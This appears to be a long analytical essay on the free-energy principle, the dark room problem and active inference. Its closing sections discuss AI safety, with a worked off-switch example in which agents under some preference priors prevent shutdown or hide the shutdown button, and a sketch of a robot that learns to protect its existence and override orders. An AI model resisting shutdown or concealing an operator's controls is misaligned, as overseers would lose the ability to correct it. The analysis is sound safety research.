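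The instability of a world was measured by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visit. The figures below show how much a novelty-seeking agent and a SMiRL agent each raised or lowered this entropy compared with an agent that acts at random. The last three worlds are Atari games.

| Game | Change made by the novelty seeker | Change made by SMiRL |
|---|---|---|
| *Doom*, shooting at enemies | -0.3 | -43.1 |
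| Tetris | 1.5 | -11.9 |
| *Doom*, dodging fireballs | -1.2 | -7.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | -26.5 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | -2.9 |
| River Raid | -5.5 | 5.8 |

In the first three games, the novelty seeker barely changes anything because the world is already about as chaotic as the agent can make it. SMiRL has a lot of chaos to remove there, and removing it takes skill. In Berzerk, random play is nearly as calm as SMiRL (the difference of 2.9 is smaller than its margin of error), so the agent has little incentive to learn to play. In River Raid, SMiRL ends up with more entropy than random play.

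The agent's expectations can also come from data supplied before the episode starts. In one variant, Berseth and colleagues filled the model's memory with pictures of a Tetris board in a box or checkerboard pattern, and the agent then built similar patterns. They also gave a walking robot's model eight recordings of walking, which helped the robot learn faster and fall less. The reward formula stayed the same, but the designer had chosen part of the history that the agent was trying to repeat.

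### Can an agent learn to prefer the dark?

A SMiRL agent uses the same model to learn what usually happens and to score what happens next. Active inference agents normally have a separate preference prior, which stays fixed however long they spend in the dark. But a designer can let the agent learn this prior. Torresan and colleagues mention one method, from a 2021 paper by Sajid and others, that uses a Dirichlet distribution over the preferences. The distribution works like a set of counts, one for each outcome, and the agent prefers outcomes in proportion to their counts.

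The agent's behavior then depends largely on what adds to the counts. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which can see the dark, the sea or a car park, starts with a count of one for each and adds one each time it observes an outcome. Since going out would tell it which view is real, it leaves the dark room as long as its preference for the dark is less than twice its preference for either view. After one look at the dark, the counts are 2, 1 and 1, and it is indifferent between staying and leaving. After two looks they are 3, 1 and 1, so it stays, and every further look strengthens its preference for the dark.

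So a learned preference can recreate the dark room problem, and in this example it takes only two looks. An agent that spent its first thousand looks outdoors would learn to prefer the outdoors just as firmly, and would take much longer to settle in the dark.

Paul and colleagues also let an agent learn its preferences, but from an external reward. Each time the agent moves from one observation to the next, it updates the desirability c of the one it has just left:

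new c = (1 - η) × old c + η × exp(reward) × c of the next observation

Here η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. An observation becomes desirable if it brings a reward or leads to something desirable, so preferences spread backward from the goal until they resemble the informed prior. The agent could then find its way while planning only one step ahead. It improved over time but did worse than the agent that planned 80 steps ahead. This agent wouldn't come to prefer a dark corner by spending a long time there, because each step there brings a small negative reward.

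The mountain-car agent had no reward to learn from, so its expectations came from exposure alone. The researchers avoided this problem by controlling what the agent was exposed to and stopping its learning before they removed the helpful forces.

### Calming the world instead of hiding from it

Hiding lowers an agent's surprise only if what it can't see doesn't count toward that surprise. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a test around this point in *Information is Power*. The agent's world has an empty "dark room" on one side and a busy room on the other, where colored dots move around until the agent "tags" them, which stops them permanently. The larger version has five dots on a 15×15 grid, and the agent sees only the 5×5 squares around it.

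An agent whose SMiRL reward was based on what it could see often hid in the empty room and left the dots moving. An agent that sought information gain found the dots and watched them, but didn't stop them. Rhinehart and colleagues' agent, IC2, found the dots and stopped them.

IC2 keeps a belief about the hidden state of the world, including things out of sight, and averages these beliefs over the episode. The aim is to make this average as certain as possible. Suppose that there is one dot, and that at every step it jumps to one of four squares at random. Here is what three ways of behaving cost or gain at each step (the example is invented):

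| Behavior | Surprise at what the agent sees | Information gain | Entropy of its average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide in the empty room | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Watch the dot | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Stop the dot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimizes surprise at what it sees has no reason to stop the dot rather than hide from it, and hiding is easier. An agent that maximizes information gain will watch the dot for as long as it moves. Only the objective in the last column favors stopping the dot, because an agent that hides doesn't know where the dot is, and if it only watches, its belief about the dot's location keeps changing.

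Rhinehart and colleagues gave IC2 a reward that differs slightly from this aim. It is the negative KL divergence of the agent's current belief from its average belief, which amounts to adding a bonus for uncertainty. They included the bonus to encourage exploration, but in the example it makes hiding as good as stopping the dot. If an agent always thinks the four squares are equally likely, its current belief matches its average belief, so the divergence is zero. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will come out and tag the dots. The evidence that IC2 did so comes from 150 test runs with agents trained from three random seeds.

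The agent also had to learn that the dots existed. Even here, curiosity came from a separate exploration policy that Rhinehart and colleagues had added. They trained it to visit places where the model predicted badly, and used what it found to improve the model. Without a good model of moving objects, they note, the agent could simply stay still.

Similar behavior appeared in two 3D worlds. In one, IC2 learned to walk up to a bouncing box and freeze it. In the other, a *Doom* arena in which the player can only turn and shoot, IC2 kept turning and reliably shot the monsters that approached. The information seeker kept a nearby monster in the center of its view and watched it. Another agent, which had the IC2 reward without the bonus for uncertainty, shot the first monsters it saw and then looked only at the quiet area it had cleared, swinging its view back and forth across it.

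Rhinehart and colleagues trace the hiding to a gap in the theory. Friston had argued that the entropy of an agent's sensations limits the entropy of the hidden states of its world. They reply that his proof requires every state of the world to correspond to a distinct observation, which is never true of an agent that can't see behind walls. Friston and colleagues recognized a similar condition in 2009, writing that low sensory entropy is enough only if the agent uses its senses to take in as much information as possible. They assumed that natural selection would ensure this, but in an artificial agent the designer has to ensure it.

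Agents that make their surroundings more predictable avoid the dark room, but Rhinehart and colleagues warn that without safeguards such an agent might learn to trap or destroy living things, because they are hard to predict.

### Switching between calm and novelty

If surprise minimizers do well in chaotic worlds and novelty seekers do well in calm ones, an agent might do better by choosing between the two strategies. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that chooses whether to maximize or minimize surprise according to how much control it has over the entropy of its world. It treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent learns which option is best by repeatedly trying options with unknown payoffs. In simple test worlds, it behaved like a surprise maximizer when entropy was low and like a surprise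 minimizer when entropy was high, and performed well at both tasks without receiving any reward for them.

Berseth and colleagues' figures suggest what an agent following a rule like this would do. In the Doom shooting game, minimizing surprise changes the entropy by 43.1 and seeking novelty by only 0.3, so the agent would minimize surprise. In Berzerk, seeking novelty changes it by 17.2 and minimizing surprise by 2.9, so the agent would seek novelty. The choice would be close in Gravitar, where the changes are 30.8 and 26.5.

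Such an agent would have a good reason to leave a dark room, where there is no entropy left to remove. But it would leave because it had stopped minimizing surprise. The rule for switching is a further objective that the designers chose, and it doesn't follow from surprise minimization.

In practice, the dark room problem tends to appear when an agent is scored only on what it observes, bases its expectations on its own recent experience, and can reach a quiet place or end the episode. The SMiRL agents that played Tetris formed their expectations this way, and they learned to play well once the researchers had left them no way to escape the falling pieces. Berseth and colleagues are probably right that the real world is unstable in many respects, such as the weather and other people. But it also has many quiet rooms, and the agent in Rhinehart and colleagues' test hid in one when it was available.

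## Does the reply leave the principle with any content of its own?

The mountain-car agent and the Tetris players all minimized surprise, but their behavior depended on where their expectations came from. In a 2012 conversation with colleagues, Thornton turned this into a dilemma for the free-energy principle. Anyone who claims that agents minimize surprise has to specify the probabilities used to measure it. Raw sensory frequencies lead to the absurd prediction that agents hide in dark rooms. But if an agent may have any model at all, some model will make whatever it does unsurprising, and the claim is true by definition.

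Thornton adds that agents may adapt to their surroundings by reducing surprise, or they may reduce surprise by adapting. In the second case, the fall in surprise is a side effect of adaptation and doesn't explain it.

The standard reply avoids the absurd prediction by giving agents evolved expectations. It avoids triviality only if something limits which expectations they can have.

### Four robots at a football match

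To show how much the choice of probabilities matters, Thornton imagines four robots that film football matches. Each one minimizes surprise and sees a blob of pink pixels in the top right corner of its picture.

| Robot | What it takes to determine a pixel's color | How surprising it finds the blob | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIN1 | Light falling on solid objects | Moderately | Moves around to get a sharper view of the blob's edge, and crashes into a barrier |
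| MIN2 | The statistics of the image itself | Hardly at all | Nothing |
| MIN3 | The neighboring pixels, with plain areas being improbable | Very | Wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room |
| MIN4 | Events in the world, much as people understand them | Extremely, because the blob is an elephant on the pitch | Flees to somewhere more predictable |

The back room with the flag is in effect a dark room for an agent that expects texture. MIN4 understands the scene best, but it moves away from the most interesting thing in the stadium. Thornton could have added more robots to his examples. He argues that until someone settles how to assign the probabilities, an unlimited number of strategies count as reducing surprise.

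### Can selection choose the model?

Clark thought this was hasty, because if only the robots that act in certain ways survive and reproduce, then selection severely limits how they can assign probabilities. Friston went further and said that although there may be infinitely many possible models, only one has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and evolution or a designer would select it. The principle could therefore specify the best inhabitant of any environment.

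Clark replied that comparing the robots requires assuming a niche (a job for them to do) and a timescale to average over, and he couldn't see that the free-energy principle provides either. Many animals share a woodland, and it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be optimal. Friston answered that the only job is to minimize free energy over time, and that if we could measure the animals' sensations, we could rank the animals by their average surprise.

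Such a ranking would have odd results. Suppose two animals look at television static, one with an eye of 100 black-or-white pixels and the other with an eye of 10. The first animal's average surprise is at least 69 nats per frame, while the second's can be as low as 6.9, so the animal with the poorer eye ranks higher. In the stadium, the ranking might well favor MIN2, for which blobs are enough. A designer would reject MIN2 because it ignores the football, but that is a judgment about the footage rather than about surprise.

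The timescale can change the ranking too. In the four-place example, the agent that dislikes the dark has an average surprise of 0.69 nats at best, while the agent that expects the dark has 0.03. Selection for low surprise would favor the agent in the dark room. Friston answers that creatures that keep their entropy low for only a short time have a higher average surprise. Suppose the agent in the dark starves after 30 days, the other has food at home, and we score the condition of a dead body at 20 nats (these numbers are invented). Over the first 30 days, the agent in the dark ranks higher. Over a year, it ranks far lower, with an average of 18.4 nats. The order changes about a day after it dies. The ranking matches survival only because we kept scoring an agent that no longer observes anything.

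Even a ranking that agreed with survival would leave out reproduction. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, describes the male funnel-web spider, which spends almost all of its life in a den, ambushing passing prey. No female will come to him there, so he has to go out into an uncertain world to mate. Every extra day in the den reduces surprise, but only males that go out will leave offspring.

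Seth replied to the dark room problem by saying that living things must let some things change to keep others the same. But a spider's den with food in it is a dark room that hunger gives the spider no reason to leave, and Godfrey-Smith objects that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping anything the same.

A defender could say that the spider's evolved model makes staying in the den improbable once he is old enough to mate. That would explain why he leaves, but such a model would have evolved because it led to offspring, whether or not it had the lowest surprise. A defender could also say that the population does the predicting, as genes for effective behavior become more common. Godfrey-Smith considers this for corals, which release eggs and sperm into the sea in response to cues and never find out whether the timing was right. He replies that "prediction" is then a metaphor, and that it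 puts no constraint on what individuals do, a point he credits to Paul Griffiths.

He grants that selection sometimes favors strategies with less variable reproductive success. But a high enough average can outweigh that advantage. If cautious animals always have 2 offspring, while bold ones have 100 a tenth of the time and otherwise none, the bold ones average 10 and would normally spread in a large population.

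Clark was right that selection limits which models survive, which partly answers Thornton. But those limits depend on what helps creatures reproduce in a particular place, and biologists have to discover that separately. Friston's stronger claim, that selection picks the model with the least surprise, seems wrong.

### Any behavior can be optimal

Without such limits, the trivial half of Thornton's dilemma is easy to prove for agents that try to match their preferences. Suppose that an agent can follow any of several policies, and that policy π leads to outcome o with probability q(o|π). The agent picks the policy with the lowest score

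D(π) = KL[q(o|π) || p(o)]

where p(o) is its preference prior. Now choose any policy, however foolish, and call it π*. Set the preference prior equal to the outcomes that this policy produces, so that p(o) = q(o|π*). Then

D(π*) = KL[q(o|π*) || q(o|π*)] = 0

A KL divergence is never negative, so no policy can score lower than π*, and π* is optimal. Another policy can equal its score only by giving every outcome the same probability as π* does.

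Suppose a robot points its camera at the pitch 70% of the time and at a blank wall 30% of the time. With a prior of 0.7 for the pitch and 0.3 for the wall, this behavior scores 0, which is optimal. Always filming the pitch scores 0.36, and always filming the wall scores 1.20. If the robot instead films only the wall, we can set the prior for the wall to 1, which makes that behavior optimal.

The proof assumes that we may choose any preference prior, even after seeing what the agent does, and that the score has no other terms. It also assumes that the agent correctly forecasts the results of its policies. If the agent's forecasts are wrong, the same argument works with those forecasts in place of the real outcomes.

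If an agent's prior matches its outcomes, minimizing average surprise may only make it stay in its most probable place, so it needs a different prior. But a flat prior gives every outcome the same surprise, so every policy is optimal.

Utility theory has the same weakness. If every outcome has the same utility, any behavior maximizes utility. We can also make any policy optimal by giving a utility of 1 to following it and 0 to doing anything else. The KL score is even more permissive. If utilities apply to single shots, the robot that divides its time 70/30 between the pitch and the wall can be optimal only if it is indifferent between them, and then any other division is just as good. With the KL score, the 70/30 division can be strictly the best.

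Friston has accepted a conclusion of this kind. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, quote a 2016 paper in which he and his coauthors wrote that some set of prior preferences "renders any behaviour (approximately) Bayes optimal". Friston and his coauthors rely on the complete class theorem, a statistical result about when decision rules count as Bayesian. They see the conclusion as an advantage because we can then always describe behavior by the preferences that would make it rational. Miłkowski and Litwin caution that this may be a misreading of the theorem, which doesn't imply that we can plausibly treat any behavior as optimal. The proof above doesn't use the theorem, so their caution doesn't affect it.

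Expected free energy is slightly more restrictive. Suppose an agent can watch one of two lights, each of which is red half the time and green half the time. One light shows whether a parcel has arrived, and the other changes at random. Any preference between red and green applies equally to both lights, but only the first gives the agent information (0.69 nats if it thought the parcel was equally likely to have arrived or not). An agent that minimizes expected free energy will therefore watch the first light, whatever its preference prior over colors. This gives the principle some content, although it comes from the information term and not from minimizing surprise. A theorist could still explain an agent that watches the random light by giving it a preference for looking at that light.

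The principle has more content if the agent has to use the same preferences for several choices. Suppose a robot chooses to film the pitch over the stands, the stands over the wall, and the wall over the pitch. If each option has only one possible result, its KL score is the surprise of that result under the prior. The pitch must then be more probable than the stands, the stands more probable than the wall, and the wall more probable than the pitch, which is impossible. Utility theory rules out the same cycle for the same reason. In both theories, a single choice is too easy to explain, but a series of choices can show that the explanation is wrong.

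### Self-prediction and self-reinforcement

Psychology had a similar dispute more than half a century earlier. B. F. Skinner tried to explain all human behavior by reinforcement, and Noam Chomsky listed ordinary activities that nobody seems to reward, such as talking to oneself or imitating the sound of a car. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves by doing these things. According to Sun and Firestone, Chomsky replied that this is either false, because talking to oneself may not be rewarding, or trivially true, because one could say the same about anything.

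Sun and Firestone worry that predictions about oneself have the same defect. If people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't stay in them, then people dance because they predict they won't stand still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds. People may really make such predictions, but then the theory could explain anything they did.

The Homeostatic Room, which meets every bodily need, is a good test of whether the principle has content of its own. Sun and Firestone quote Hohwy's view that our expected states depend on what it takes to maintain homeostasis. This version of the theory predicts that people would happily stay in the room, which is probably false, though nobody has run the experiment. Adding expectations about friends and hikes makes the theory fit again, but only because we have added whatever people seem to want.

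Sun and Firestone object that the optimism reply tacitly assumes desires. An optimist predicts that what she wants will happen, so we can't tell which of her predictions are optimistic until we know what she wants. Their example is an ascetic, who might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation where someone else would predict a feast with friends. They add that we can't define optimism by evolutionary success instead, because the ascetic isn't bound by her evolved drives.

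A defender could drop the word "optimistic" and refer only to precision, which one can define without mentioning desires. But if we can find out which predictions are precise only by watching what the ascetic does, the explanation is as empty as Skinner's.

### Are ordinary explanations any better?

Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that explanations in terms of desires are often circular too. The usual explanation of why people do charitable things, for example, is that they want to act charitably. Van de Cruys and colleagues say predictive processing can explain more, because it includes an account of how people learn their goals and when they act on them.

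The first part of this reply is fair, but it accepts the dilemma. It shows that beliefs and desires can also explain too much, but it doesn't show that predictions explain more. Also, someone who says that people give to charity because they want to help isn't claiming that a single principle explains all behavior, so it matters less if her explanation has little content.

Van de Cruys and colleagues have a better defense. They say that once we specify an organism and its niche, including its body, brain and initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error. The theory then makes specific predictions about how the organism will act and revise its expectations.

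This answers the dilemma, provided that researchers specify the expectations before they see the behavior. For example, once we know that the mountain-car agent expects to reach the parking spot and that its engine is weak, we can work out that it will first back away from the spot, which is not obvious in advance. However, an agent that maximized reward would also back away first, so the behavior doesn't favor surprise minimization over its rivals. And researchers still have to specify which states the organism expects to be in, which is what the dark room problem was about.

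*The Problems with Prediction* describes a trade-off. If predictive processing is only a theory of the brain, its defenders need some other explanation of why people expect food and company instead of darkness. They can get one by widening the theory to say that evolution also minimizes surprise and builds in the right expectations. But widening the theory increases the risk that it has no empirical content.

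*The Problems with Prediction* uses an example from Gershman and Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket, since wealth would be a very improbable state for her. The suggested answer is that she has a deeper expectation of being fed and acquiring resources, which outweighs her experience of poverty. This is plausible, but if she had torn up the ticket, a defender of the principle could have said that her experience of poverty outweighed the deeper expectation. To predict what she will do, we would need to know the strength of both expectations before she decides.

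### A framework instead of a hypothesis

Other defenders accept that the principle is true by definition but deny that this is a fault. In the conversation with Thornton and colleagues, Friston says that dark-room agents can exist only if something can survive indefinitely in dark rooms, and that "the tautology here is deliberate". He compares the principle to natural selection, where creatures are here because they are fit, and are fit because they are here.

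Hohwy develops the comparison with evolution by noting that almost any trait can be described as improving fitness. A neuroscientist once wrote a hoax paper on why gentlemen prefer blondes, and some readers took it seriously. Nobody rejects evolution because of this, since there is so much detailed evidence for it. Hohwy concludes that silly applications don't refute the free-energy principle either, though he admits that it has far less evidence behind it. Predictions about surprise also require more information than predictions about fitness. A biologist who knows how an animal lives can often say in advance which of two traits will lead to more offspring, as Godfrey-Smith does for the spiders. To predict surprise, the biologist would also have to know what expectations the animal is supposed to have.

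Seth and colleagues call the principle "a framework, not a testable hypothesis in and of itself". They suggest testing the models it generates by seeing which formula for expected free energy best describes how agents escape from dark rooms. They cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that because a research program is hard to refute outright, one should judge it by whether it keeps making progress. But if experiments ruled out one of the formulas, researchers could replace it and keep the principle.

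Sun and Firestone find the distinction "a little too clever". They write that reinforcement isn't a falsifiable hypothesis either, but the thesis that reinforcement captures everything about us is falsifiable. They likewise ask which parts of mental life the free-energy framework helps to explain, and why anyone should prefer it to the many other ways of redescribing the mind. Skinner at least had a reason for preferring his, because he thought inner mental states were unscientific.

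Friston compares the free-energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't by itself determine the path of a planet or a river. The comparison seems fair, but it limits what one can conclude from the free-energy principle. A contributor to the discussion of *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* points out that Hamiltonian mechanics, a closely related part of physics, applies to everything, so it would be nonsense to say that stars burn hydrogen "as a consequence" of it. Likewise, if the free-energy principle applies to every living thing by definition, it can't explain why one animal leaves a dark room while another stays.

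### Recent exchanges

The dispute has continued along similar lines, though some critics now use harsher language. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* accuses the principle's supporters of presenting a tautology as an insight and ordinary feedback control as active inference. Mangalam (2025) argues more specifically, in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, that researchers rarely observe priors directly and often fit them to the data afterwards. He also objects that "precision" can mean the gain of a neural signal in one study and a person's confidence in another. His main target is the theory that brains carry out Bayesian inference, but his complaint about priors applies directly to the dark room.

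On the other side, *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) defends the principle against the charge that it confuses a model with the thing modeled. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston replies to Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), which argues that generative models can explain the brain only by idealizing it. Friston says that the brain behaves "as if" it were making inferences, and that this description can be exact at a suitable scale. An astronomer can calculate the moon's path without error by treating it as a sphere, although someone landing there would need to know about the craters. *Response to Karl Friston* maintains that the idealization is needed.

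Even if Friston is right about this, it doesn't help with Thornton's dilemma. Friston says that the "as if" description applies to any brain, so it must apply both to brains that leave the dark room and to brains that stay. The description could be exact without settling whether a given animal will leave or stay.

### What could count against it?

Hohwy suggests that a creature could refute the principle by keeping itself within a limited range of states without ever acting or changing its model. He admits that a rock does something like this, and that we would hardly call it a creature. He also suggests a more practical test, which is to check whether signals from higher to lower levels of the brain carry predictions about precision. The theory requires them to, so evidence that they don't would count against it.

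This second test is about how brains work, and Miłkowski and Litwin, who leave the free-energy principle aside, agree that predictive processing is testable at that level. The more specific versions of the theory include, for example, the claim that separate units in the brain represent predictions and errors. But a theory can also fail by allowing too much, and they think this is the more serious problem. If a theory can just as easily produce a model of something that never happens as of something that does, a good fit to the data is weak evidence for it.

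Miłkowski and Litwin give an example from vision. Supporters of predictive processing had explained why the brain processes what an object is and where it is in separate pathways by saying that you can't infer an object's location from its identity. In 2021, Pitcher and Ungerleider argued for a third pathway, which deals with faces, bodies and movement in social situations. Supporters could easily extend their explanation by adding "who" to "what" and "where", but nobody had used the theory to predict a third pathway. Miłkowski and Litwin add that a long enough time horizon can also make almost any behavior look optimal.

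Hohwy offers the most useful defense against this. He says researchers should have independent evidence for a prior before using it to explain anything. They have such evidence for some priors in perception, such as the expectations that light comes from above, that objects move fairly slowly, and that other people are looking at us. If one experiment establishes that a person expects light from above, we can use that to predict how she will see a shaded surface in another experiment, and the prediction could be wrong.

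The same method could in principle work for the dark room. Researchers could estimate an animal's preference for darkness, food and company from one set of choices, then predict whether it would leave a room it had never seen. That would escape Thornton's dilemma, but psychologists and economists already test theories of desire this way. A correct prediction would support surprise minimization in particular only if a rival theory predicted something different from the same data. The two might differ because an agent with the KL score tends to match a whole distribution, so it should sometimes choose the less preferred place even when it has nothing to learn there.

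An engineer can write down the preference prior before the agent acts, so she doesn't have to infer it from behavior. If she had built MIN4, she could have worked out that it would run away from an elephant, and chosen different probabilities.

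## If preferences decide behavior, where would an agent's safety come from?

Some active inference researchers, including Friston, claim that an agent's safety depends on more than the probabilities its designer chooses. They say the framework itself makes agents safer because of how those agents represent their goals and choose their actions.

### The case for safety by design

Much of the case comes from people at VERSES, a Los Angeles company that promotes active inference as a technology, so it is partly a company's argument for its own approach. In a white paper, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) call most current AI systems "black boxes". They say that an active inference agent has explicit beliefs, which an auditor can query and examine after something goes wrong. They also say that it can learn to take its users'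 perspective, and that it tries to satisfy many preferences at once, whereas a reward maximizer pushes a single number as high as it can. They admit that biased data would still produce biased systems and that technical means alone can't fix this.

The most detailed proposal is *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, a 2024 research roadmap by Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues. They define an agent's well-being as the logarithm of the probability that its model gives to its data, so harm is surprise. A machine is aligned with a person if it behaves the way things should behave according to her model. To help her, it would infer her model and act to keep her harm low. They also claim that minimizing expected free energy makes agents cautious, so an assistant would ask what an unclear request means before acting on it. Nobody has built such an agent, and Da Costa and colleagues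 say that the ability to represent people whose models differ from the agent's own "remains to be developed".

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, by Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), calls the framework "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". Users can write the agent's goals into its model, and any difference in behavior can be traced to a difference between models. The agent also avoids risks, which would matter in robot-assisted surgery.

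Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim in *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, which Friston co-wrote. They say that if an active inference agent does something unexpected, the cause must be wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or mistaken assumptions in its model, because its decision rule is always the same. This is useful for debugging, but it also means that the decision rule won't stop an agent whose preferences are dangerous.

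### What the dark room reply concedes

The standard reply to the dark room problem supports an argument against safety by design:

1. Minimizing surprise doesn't by itself keep an agent out of a dark room. What keeps it out is a preference prior that makes the dark improbable.
2. The same prior determines what else the agent seeks or avoids, including how it treats people.
3. Two agents can therefore minimize surprise equally well, though one is harmless and the other is dangerous.
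4. So a designer who wants a safe agent has to put the safety into the prior.

The third step is hard to dispute, since every behavior is optimal under some prior. Supporters of the framework accept much of the argument. Da Costa and colleagues write that what an agent does is "a function of and only of the generative model", and that choosing the right model is an open problem.

The first step needs a qualification, because a curious agent with no aversion to the dark will also go out, at least until it has learned what is outside. The conclusion is also too simple, because a good prior isn't enough to make an agent safe. A medical robot may strongly prefer healthy patients and still poison one if it is wrong about a drug. Safety can also come from outside the agent, as when an engineer puts the power switch in a locked room that the robot can't enter. Wilson and colleagues argue that outside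 controls like this become less effective as agents gain control over their surroundings, and that governing agents will increasingly mean shaping their preferences. If they are right, the prior matters more as agents become more capable, but they didn't test any controls.

A low free energy score is therefore also poor evidence of safety, because the agent's own prior sets the standard. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly argues that it makes little sense to evaluate an agent relative to the prior beliefs its designer gave it, because those beliefs are part of what is being evaluated. It recommends using the beliefs of the designer or a third party instead. The same reasoning seems to apply to preferences.

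### A principle that applies to everything

Another argument is that the free-energy principle is too general to be what makes a system safe. According to the VERSES white paper, the theory applies to things "from rocks to rockstars", and everything that exists can be described as making inferences. If the principle is true of everything that persists, it is also true of a computer virus that has survived for ten years by spreading.

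A defender can answer that the proposal is to build agents with explicit models and preferences, which most computer viruses lack, and not just to have a system obey the principle. That answer works for the principle, but *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* makes a similar claim about active inference itself, namely that any reinforcement learning agent that meets the theory's assumptions behaves exactly like some active inference agent with suitable predictions and preferences. The main assumption is that a detailed enough description of the environment determines everything the agent does. Suppose that a trading program trained on reward meets these assumptions and learns to manipulate the market. Some active inference agent would then manipulate the market in the same way. If that agent is any safer, it must be because someone can read its preferences and notice the problem.

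### An agent with an off switch

Suppose an operator is about to switch an agent off, and the agent can permit or prevent this. Its preference prior covers two outcomes, "off" and "active". This example uses invented numbers and leaves out information gain for now.

| Probability of "off" in the prior | Surprise if it permits shutdown | Surprise if it prevents shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
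| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

All three agents follow the same rule. The agent in the top row prevents the shutdown, the one in the middle row is indifferent to it, and the one in the bottom row permits it. The agent in the bottom row would also turn itself off as soon as it started work if it could reach the switch.

The top row is a problem for the standard reply to the dark room. A designer can get an agent out of dark rooms by giving it a firm expectation of staying active and receiving varied input. But an agent that is off is inactive and receives no input, so the same expectation gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. A designer could choose a prior that makes dark rooms improbable and still treats "off" as acceptable, but would have to think of shutdown separately. Theorists who model their agents on living things may be especially likely to miss this, because the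 theory begins with systems that keep themselves in existence. The VERSES white paper, for example, says that an intelligent system should seek observations consistent with "its own continued existence".

Making the expectation depend on the operator helps, but it can still leave the agent with a reason to hide the shutdown button. Suppose the prior gives "off" a probability of 0.99 if the operator presses the button, and "active" a probability of 0.99 if not. After a press, permitting shutdown now has a surprise of 0.01 nats and preventing it has a surprise of 4.61. But if the prior also gives a press a probability of only 0.05, and the agent can hide the button, it will. No press followed by normal activity has a probability of 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94 and a surprise of 0.06, while a press followed by shutdown has a probability of 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.05 and a surprise of 3.01. Giving a press a probability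 of 0.5 would make the agent indifferent to the button, but the designer would have to get this right too.

The result also depends on how the agent totals its surprise. Suppose it adds up surprise over time and counts "off" only once, because it observes nothing afterward. Then even the agent in the top row accumulates 0.01 nats for each moment it stays active, and after about 458 moments its total surprise is higher than if it had shut down. An agent that plans that far ahead would prefer to be switched off, much like the *Doom* players that learned to die as soon as possible.

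Da Costa and colleagues come close to this problem in their roadmap, where they sketch how a robot might follow Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Only the First Law, which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm, goes into the robot's preferences. They expect the robot to learn the other two. They count disobeying people as harm because it surprises those people, so the robot learns to obey. And since it can prevent harm only while it exists, it "might learn to protect its own existence". In their sketch, the robot ranks preventing harm above obedience, and obedience above protecting itself. An order to shut down would therefore work only if the robot thought people would be no worse off without it. They recognize that such robots might override explicit orders for people's own good, and suggest limiting what the robots can do until they understand people well enough.

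### Does curiosity make an agent safer?

Behavior also depends on the form of the objective. Two agents with the same preferences can behave differently if one minimizes expected free energy and the other maximizes reward. The most visible difference is that expected free energy includes a term for information gain.

An assistant that asks before acting is probably safer than one that guesses. But curiosity gives the agent with the off switch a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't learn anything while it is off. Suppose staying active would answer a yes-or-no question on which the agent has even odds, an information gain of 0.69 nats. The agent in the middle row, which was indifferent, would then prevent the shutdown. It would permit shutdown only if its prior made "off" more than twice as probable as "active".

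Wilson and colleagues found that seeking information can also increase an agent's control. Their agent is in a small maze with cheese in one side arm and an electric shock in the other, and it cannot leave a side arm once it enters. A third location has a cue that shows which arm holds the cheese. They measure the agent's "empowerment", which is roughly the number of different outcomes it can reliably choose between, in bits. Empowerment is zero in either side arm. It is 1 bit at the start, because left and right are the same gamble until the agent sees the cue. After seeing the cue, the agent can choose among three distinct outcomes, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

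The agent never set out to gain control. It went to the cue for the information, and the control came as a by-product. Wilson and colleagues present this as a sign of greater agency, and in a maze it is harmless. But control is useful for almost any goal, including bad ones, so the result suggests that curiosity makes agents more capable rather than safer. Shutdown is also a trap in their sense, since nothing the agent does afterward makes any difference. (One small maze, designed so that the cue would help, can't show how common this pattern is.)

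### Are these agents cautious?

The claim that the agent is cautious rests on another way of writing expected free energy, as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the KL divergence of the agent's predicted outcomes from its preferred ones. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would be about its observations if it knew the true state.

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* illustrates the difference with a T-shaped maze. For each step the agent spends there, one top arm pays $1,000 and the other costs $1,000. The bottom arm holds a cue that shows which is which. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. The paper compares three agents:

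| Agent | First move | Result after two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | Goes to the cue | $1,000 for certain |
| Reward maximizer | Picks any location at random, including staying put | Varies, and is worse on average if it stays put |
| Reward plus information gain | Leaves the middle, then picks at random | $2,000, $1,000 or nothing, with equal probability |

The third agent earns $1,000 on average, the same as the active inference agent, so they differ only in how much they gamble. The second agent does worse mainly because it considers only the payoff of its first move, which averages zero everywhere. A reward maximizer that planned both moves and accounted for what it would learn would always leave the middle.

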